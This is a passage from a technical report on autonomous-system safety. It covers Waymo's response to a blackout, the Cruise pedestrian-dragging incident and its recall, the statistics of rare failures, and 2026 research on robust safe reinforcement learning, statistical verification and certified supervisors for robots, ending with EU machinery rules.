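Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can react sooner. It said it can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing, it added that it had increased training for emergency line staff and begun to rank problems by urgency.

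The second change addresses the cause of this particular backlog but does not raise the number of requests staff can answer, so another event that affects many cars at once could still overload the staff. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some had to be towed after running out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo blamed congestion, and it is unclear whether slow remote assistance contributed.

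The fleet has also grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 for faults unrelated to the blackout. With 70 people on duty, there would be one person for every 64 cars. Waymo may have hired more staff since March, but at the hearing it would not say when it would increase its capacity.

Most of the official findings of 2026 come from the city rather than the state. San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to make companies test them in exercises with local agencies. In response to the commission's questions, Waymo said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers exemptions, permits, airports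 and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on the blackout or emergency plans. It has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles later restricted Waymo for a different reason. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the order, which followed cases of cars driving through road works.

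### The Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

The Cruise collision happened on 2 October 2023, less than two months after the commission authorized the company to continue its driverless service. Cruise later commissioned a two-part investigation. According to Koopman (2024), a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, it consisted of a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mostly about who knew and said what, and a redacted 86-page technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

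News accounts of Exponent's findings, including IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, give this sequence:

1. A car with a human driver, one lane over and a car length ahead, hit a woman. The Cruise car's software had correctly detected and tracked both her and the other car.
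2. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Its sensors registered that first collision, and it slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident.
3. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped.
4. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact from the side. The programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying there.
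5. The car drove on with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent also found that one of the car's side cameras showed the woman's lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Doing so could have kept the car from moving.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to many real side impacts, because a damaged car stopped in a traffic lane blocks traffic and may be hit. Here, the manoeuvre caused further injury because it depended on an incorrect classification. The robot arm monitor that shares its policy's vision network has a similar weakness.

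How certain must the car be before it moves? Let p be the probability that somebody is underneath, H the harm of driving over them, and C the harm of blocking the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

p × H < C

If H is a thousand times C, p has to be below 0.1%, so a classification that is right 99% of the time would not be good enough, although it might look excellent in a test report.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. The new version made a car stay where it was after a collision of this kind instead of pulling over. Cruise estimated in its recall report to the federal road safety regulator that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 to 100 million miles.

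By then the California Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Cruise acknowledges that the department did this on 24 October partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting on the morning after the accident. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The company eventually shut down.

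The recall made Cruise's cars behave more like Waymo's, which stand still when their software can't resolve a situation. Standing still protects a person trapped under the car, but if hundreds of cars do it on a dark evening, an ambulance may not get through. Neither standing still nor moving is safe in every situation, so a test of a fallback has to include the situations in which it does harm.

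### What a hundred million miles reveal

After the blackout, Waymo pointed to its more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. At the March hearing, it also claimed that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. The blackout does not contradict these figures, which are evidence about crashes that happen often enough to count. A city may reasonably care more about those crashes than about problems on one evening.

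The driving record is weaker evidence about rare events. The bound from failure-free trials allows a rate of up to one in 33 million miles after 100 million miles without a particular kind of accident. If the accident happens once in 100 million miles, the rarer end of Cruise's estimate, a fleet would have a 37% chance of driving that far without having one. Driving is also an inefficient way to test what a car does after a collision, because almost no miles contain one. A simulation can test this directly by placing a pedestrian under the car.

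The number of miles driven is almost irrelevant for an event that affects the whole fleet, because the bound assumes independent trials and the 829 cars in the blackout were all part of a single trial. If a fleet had come through five outages as large as the one in December without trouble, that record would still be compatible with failure in up to 45% of such outages. Waymo's earlier outages were smaller, so they provide even weaker evidence.

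Koopman, quoted in the Cyprus Mail report, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. One practical test would be to send the remote staff as many simulated requests as a citywide blackout would produce, along with calls to the emergency line, and measure how long the last car waits for a response.

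## Whether training and certification against disturbances close the gap

Most of the weaknesses described so far come from something developers left out of training or never checked. The H1's training included no speed limit, and π0.5's included images of the table from only one camera position. Developers can correct such omissions before deployment by varying the disturbances during training, making the limits part of what the policy optimizes, and verifying the finished policy over a stated range of conditions. Some of these methods already work. Retraining against an adversary stopped the DARPA policy from falling, and training with random delays helped robot arms cope with slow computation.

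### Training under varied disturbances

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 algorithms designed for robustness with six standard ones, mostly on simple simulated tasks such as hopping on one leg, opening a door or steering a car. The main comparison used 220 changed conditions, most of them physical. For the walking robots, gravity, body shape and motor strength changed by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the strongest. Another 44 conditions included noisy observations, altered actions and delays.

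On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy and 100 a good one, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. Part of the robust algorithms' advantage comes from the algorithms they build on. Each family of robust methods scored between 0 and 7 points higher, on average, than the algorithms it builds on.

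Robustness sometimes carried over to disturbances that training had not included. One method that varied the physics of the walking robots by up to 10% during training did best under both changed physics and delayed actions. Another that trained against an adversary corrupting its observations did best under both observation and action errors.

The hopping robot lost about two-thirds of its score when its commands took effect only one or two control steps (8 to 16 ms) late. All the disturbances together did more harm than any one alone, even with the strongest robust algorithms.

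### Giving the policy a safety budget

Chen and colleagues also tested five methods in simulation, on a Franka arm opening a drawer and on a Unitree G1 humanoid. All five build on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two are robust safe methods, designed to maximize reward while keeping a cost within a set limit.

The more successful of these, SPiDR-PPO, simulates each step under several versions of the physics and adds a penalty where the results disagree:

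training cost = measured cost + 0.075 × variance of the predicted next state

This discourages actions whose outcome depends on details that the designers do not know, such as the exact friction of the drawer handle.

In the drawer task, a violation score rises when the arm reaches its joint limits, and each run is allowed a score of up to 20. The test used 14 conditions beyond the training ranges, including stiffer or looser joints, slippery handles and longer delays. SPiDR-PPO opened the drawer in 99.6% of runs and stayed within the allowed score in 84%. A version of PPO trained with varied physics but no cap on the score opened the drawer just as often but exceeded 20 in every run.

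One can tell these two policies apart from a log of joint positions but not from a success score. The comparison also suggests that a policy can respect the joint limits without losing task performance. Still, SPiDR-PPO exceeded the budget in about one run in six, and a joint can reach its limit even when the policy stays within the budget.

The humanoid test delayed commands by 20 to 80 ms and counted how often the robot was still upright after 20 s. With the two policies that had the highest walking scores, the robot stayed upright in only about a quarter of these runs. It stayed upright most often with SPiDR-PPO. However, the humanoid's training ranges included delays of 20 to 60 ms, so only the longest test delay was new.

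Chen and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, particularly SPiDR-PPO, kept both performance and safety high on both tasks. This is good evidence that developers can train for a limit specified in advance, though it comes from simulation, with three training runs per method.

The result for a VLA is less encouraging. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 to insert a battery into a computer mouse with two simulated arms, then changed eight factors one at a time. The policy retained 95% of its nominal performance under the largest gravity change and 33% under the strongest image blur. The blur altered the images by only 13%, while changing the brightness altered them about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. The size of an image change is therefore a poor guide to how much performance will fall.

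Performance here means how closely the joints follow a recorded demonstration, so a robot would score badly if it inserted the battery by a different route and well if it followed the recording closely but just missed the slot. The gravity result may also be partly due to the low-level controller, which pulls each joint toward its target whatever the load.

This VLA was not trained with any of the robust methods, so its sensitivity to blur does not show that they fail on such policies. The methods have yet to be shown to reduce that sensitivity, because in most of the library's tasks the policy receives positions and speeds directly and does not have to extract them from images.

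### Teaching a humanoid to keep its feet apart

*Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (Paredes and Hereid, 2026) trains a walking policy for a simulated Digit humanoid. The policy chooses where the swinging foot will land and how far the torso leans. A simple pendulum model then predicts the robot's state at the next touchdown, so the training software can penalize a bad step before the robot takes it.

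One of the constraints keeps the feet at least 8 cm apart sideways, so that the legs do not cross. If B is the distance between the feet minus 8 cm, the condition is

B at the next touchdown ≥ (1 − γ) × B now

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the barrier condition from the H1's safety filter, applied once per footstep. Training subtracts reward whenever a chosen step is predicted to break this condition or one of the others, which limit how far the body moves from the standing foot and how much energy it carries. A runtime filter can enforce the same conditions by moving the planned foothold to the nearest permitted one.

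The researchers tested the policy with and without the safety terms and the filter. The robot accelerated to 1.2 m/s on flat ground while forces of 300 N forward and 300 N sideways pushed it for 0.4 s at a time.

| Training | Violation measure, filter off | Violation measure, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety terms | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| With safety terms | 0.13 | 0 |

The measure adds up how far the spacing fell short of 8 cm at each touchdown, then divides the total by the worst version's total. Three steps with the feet 7 cm apart therefore count the same as one step with the feet 5 cm apart. The drop from 1.00 to 0.13 means that the total shortfall fell by 87%, but the number of violations may have fallen by a different amount. The measure excludes leg motion between touchdowns, torque, joint speed and falls. Each value comes from a single simulated trial.

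Still, the improvement plausibly came from the wider steps the robot took with the safety terms. Without those terms, its feet stayed close to the 8 cm limit for most of the walk, so a push easily took them past it. A tester could have seen this narrow margin by logging foot positions. The filter alone left some violations because the low-level controller did not place the feet exactly where the filter specified. Combining the filter with the safety terms removed those violations, but the robot's sideways speed then swung more widely and took longer to settle.

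### Verifying a policy over a region

Training can make a policy safer without establishing how safe it is. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) combines training with a statistical test for a quadrotor and a cart that balances a pole.

Their operating region is a set of starting states. A state of the cart consists of four numbers: its position and speed, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The quadrotor's state has twelve. The region is an ellipsoid,

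Ω = {s : sᵀPs ≤ 1}

where s is the state and the matrix P sets the length and direction of each axis. The researchers start with a small ellipsoid in which they can prove that a simple controller respects the limits, provided that a linear model describes the system. They then try to enlarge it one axis at a time.

The disturbance model for the more robust of their two policies consists of random errors, drawn afresh at each of the 50 control steps per second. The errors in the observations have a standard deviation of 5% of each reading, and those in the actions have one of 1% of the physical limit. A scenario is a starting state drawn evenly from Ω together with one sequence of these errors. For each region, the software:

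1. trains the network on a small set of scenarios;
2. runs the trained network on newly drawn scenarios;
3. adds any scenario that breaks a limit or scores too low to the training set, and resumes training;
4. accepts the region once the network passes the test without such a failure.

The guarantee for a network that passes is

Pr(a limit is broken or the reward is below (1 − τ)β) ≤ ε

with confidence of at least 1 − δ. Here β is the lowest reward in the training scenarios and τ is a small allowance. Both ε and δ are 0.01 in the experiments. In words, the researchers can be 99% confident that at most one scenario in a hundred goes wrong, if the scenarios come from the same region and disturbance model as in the test, and only for runs of the tested length.

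A network that completes 459 scenarios without a failure can be claimed, with 99% confidence, to have a failure rate below 1%, since 0.99^459 is just below 0.01. Repeated testing weakens this claim. If each inadequate network has up to a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes could be as high as 18%. A single fresh test of the final network would avoid this problem.

Sampling evenly from a twelve-dimensional region also puts most of the tests near its edge. About 72% of the volume lies in the outermost tenth of the ellipsoid's radius, so the test concentrates on difficult starting states. But the inner half of the radius contains only 1/4,096 of the volume, so a network could fail from every state there and still meet the 1% bound. This is unlikely, but a separate test near the centre, where a machine spends much of its time, would rule it out.

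The verified regions had 6.14 times the volume of the initial ones for the cart and 224 times for the quadrotor. Both increases correspond to axes about 57% longer on average. The quadrotor's ratio is larger because its region has more dimensions, so the same lengthening increases its volume more.

The table shows the estimated share of scenarios in which each method broke a limit. The other four methods are versions of SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and all were trained with varied physics.

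| Method | Cart, initial region | Cart, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical verification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.7% | 20.2% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| SAC with a stability reward | 2.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 15.0% |
| SAC with safety constraints | 2.6% | 7.1% | 47.6% | 54.1% |
| SAC correcting a simple controller | 5.0% | 8.4% | 14.6% | 40.7% |

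The four SAC versions reached similar total rewards on each system during training, but their violation rates on the quadrotor ranged from about 5% to 48% in the initial region. The trained policies therefore still needed checking, even when the training objective included safety constraints.

### What happened on the hardware

Curcio and colleagues then ran their verified networks on a real cart and a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. The network trained with random errors settled the cart in 1.2 to 1.7 s in all six conditions. The simple controller with the mathematical proof took at least 2.4 s and often nearly the full 20 s run. On the quadrotor, the network trained with random errors followed the course most accurately, while the controller with the proof failed with the fan on.

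This is a strong result for robustness, but the certificate does not explain it, because the disturbance model contains no fan. The guarantee assumes that scenarios in use come from the distribution the software sampled. If a share q of real runs falls outside it, and the rest match it, the most that the certificate can establish is

Pr(violation) ≤ (1 − q)ε + q

With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.05, the bound is about 6%. If the fan is on in every run, q is 1 and the bound is 100%, so the certificate provides no information.

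A steady wind also affects the cart differently from the sampled errors, which are random and partly cancel out. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 N, or 1% of the cart's force limit. Over one second, or 50 steps, a steady force of 0.1 N gives the cart about seven times as much momentum as these errors typically do. Verification against random errors therefore may not cover a steady force of the same size.

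A certificate can also fail because the simulator differs from the real machine. Networks verified on the small initial region did badly in later tests. One could not balance the pole, and neither of the two quadrotor networks completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The researchers conclude that a policy needs a large verified region before deployment. That fits their results, but they did not test the SAC policies on the hardware, so we do not know how well the region's size predicts real performance in general.

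### A supervisor with a proof

Instead of estimating how often a learned policy fails, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, add a supervisor that can prove its own commands safe under stated assumptions. The learned part tells a robot arm how fast and in which direction to move its hand at each position. The supervisor uses a much simpler model, in which the hand is a point whose acceleration it can choose:

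dv/dt = u + e, with −w ≤ e ≤ w

Here v is the hand's velocity, u is the chosen acceleration, and e is any error up to the bound w. Before the run, the software divides all positions and velocities into a grid of cells. For each cell and available acceleration, it works out every cell the hand could reach, allowing for the worst errors. It then finds the winning set, the cells from which some sequence of accelerations brings the hand to its goal without hitting anything.

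At runtime, the supervisor accepts the ordinary command if every cell it could lead to is in the winning set. Otherwise, it looks up the certified accelerations for the current cell and picks one that stays close to the learned motion.

The proof covers every sequence of errors within the bound, including a steady push and errors chosen by an adversary. This is its main advantage over statistical verification, which covers only typical sequences from a disturbance model and allows a small share of failures.

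The supervisor's test consisted of 300 simulated runs in which a Franka arm traced handwriting. All but 17 included obstacles, disturbances or both. The supervised arm succeeded in 95.67% of runs, compared with 65.67% for a controller with a barrier-function filter. It had no collisions and never exceeded its limits on hand speed or acceleration. With the other controller, the arm collided in 18% of runs and exceeded the acceleration limit in 43%, but that controller used settings from an earlier study that may not have suited these tasks.

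It is less clear how often the supervised runs exceeded a joint's torque limit, because the researchers do not count these violations separately. Any run that exceeded the limit counted as a failure, so at most 13 runs can have done so. The researchers attribute most of the 13 failures to timeouts and joint limits. Twelve of the failures occurred when a neural network had learned the motion, and only one occurred with the two simpler kinds of model.

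The supervisor can miss a joint limit because its model contains only the hand. With 50 grid cells per dimension, modeling the position and velocity of a hand moving in a plane takes about 6 million cells, while including the positions and speeds of seven joints would take about 6 × 10²³.

The guarantee also requires the arm to produce the commanded acceleration to within w. If a motor saturates and the hand brakes much less than planned, the hand can end up in a cell the proof did not cover. The obstacle map must also be correct, and the safety margin must cover the whole tool. If obstacles move, the software must recompute the winning set during the run. If it finds no solution, the arm may carry out the ordinary command without any guarantee.

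The researchers pushed the hand of a real Franka arm off its path and added a virtual obstacle. In the runs they describe, the arm recovered and stopped within 10 mm of its goal. These runs show that the method works on hardware, but they are too few to measure how reliably its assumptions hold there.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them to keep them safe. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Machines placed on the EU market before that date fall under the older Machinery Directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

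A defined movement space is similar to the operating regions in these studies, but restricting where a machine may move does not by itself limit how hard it pushes or how late it reacts.

It is also unclear whether the requirement covers a policy that stays fixed after training. "Self-evolving" ordinarily describes a machine that keeps changing in use, which would exclude most of the policies discussed here. A broader reading would include any behaviour a machine has learned, and so would cover fixed policies, which can fail under new disturbances too.

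The European Union changed its rules on AI in machines again in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to avoid overlaps between them. According to Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. If it takes until then, the Machinery Regulation will have applied for about a year and a half without them.
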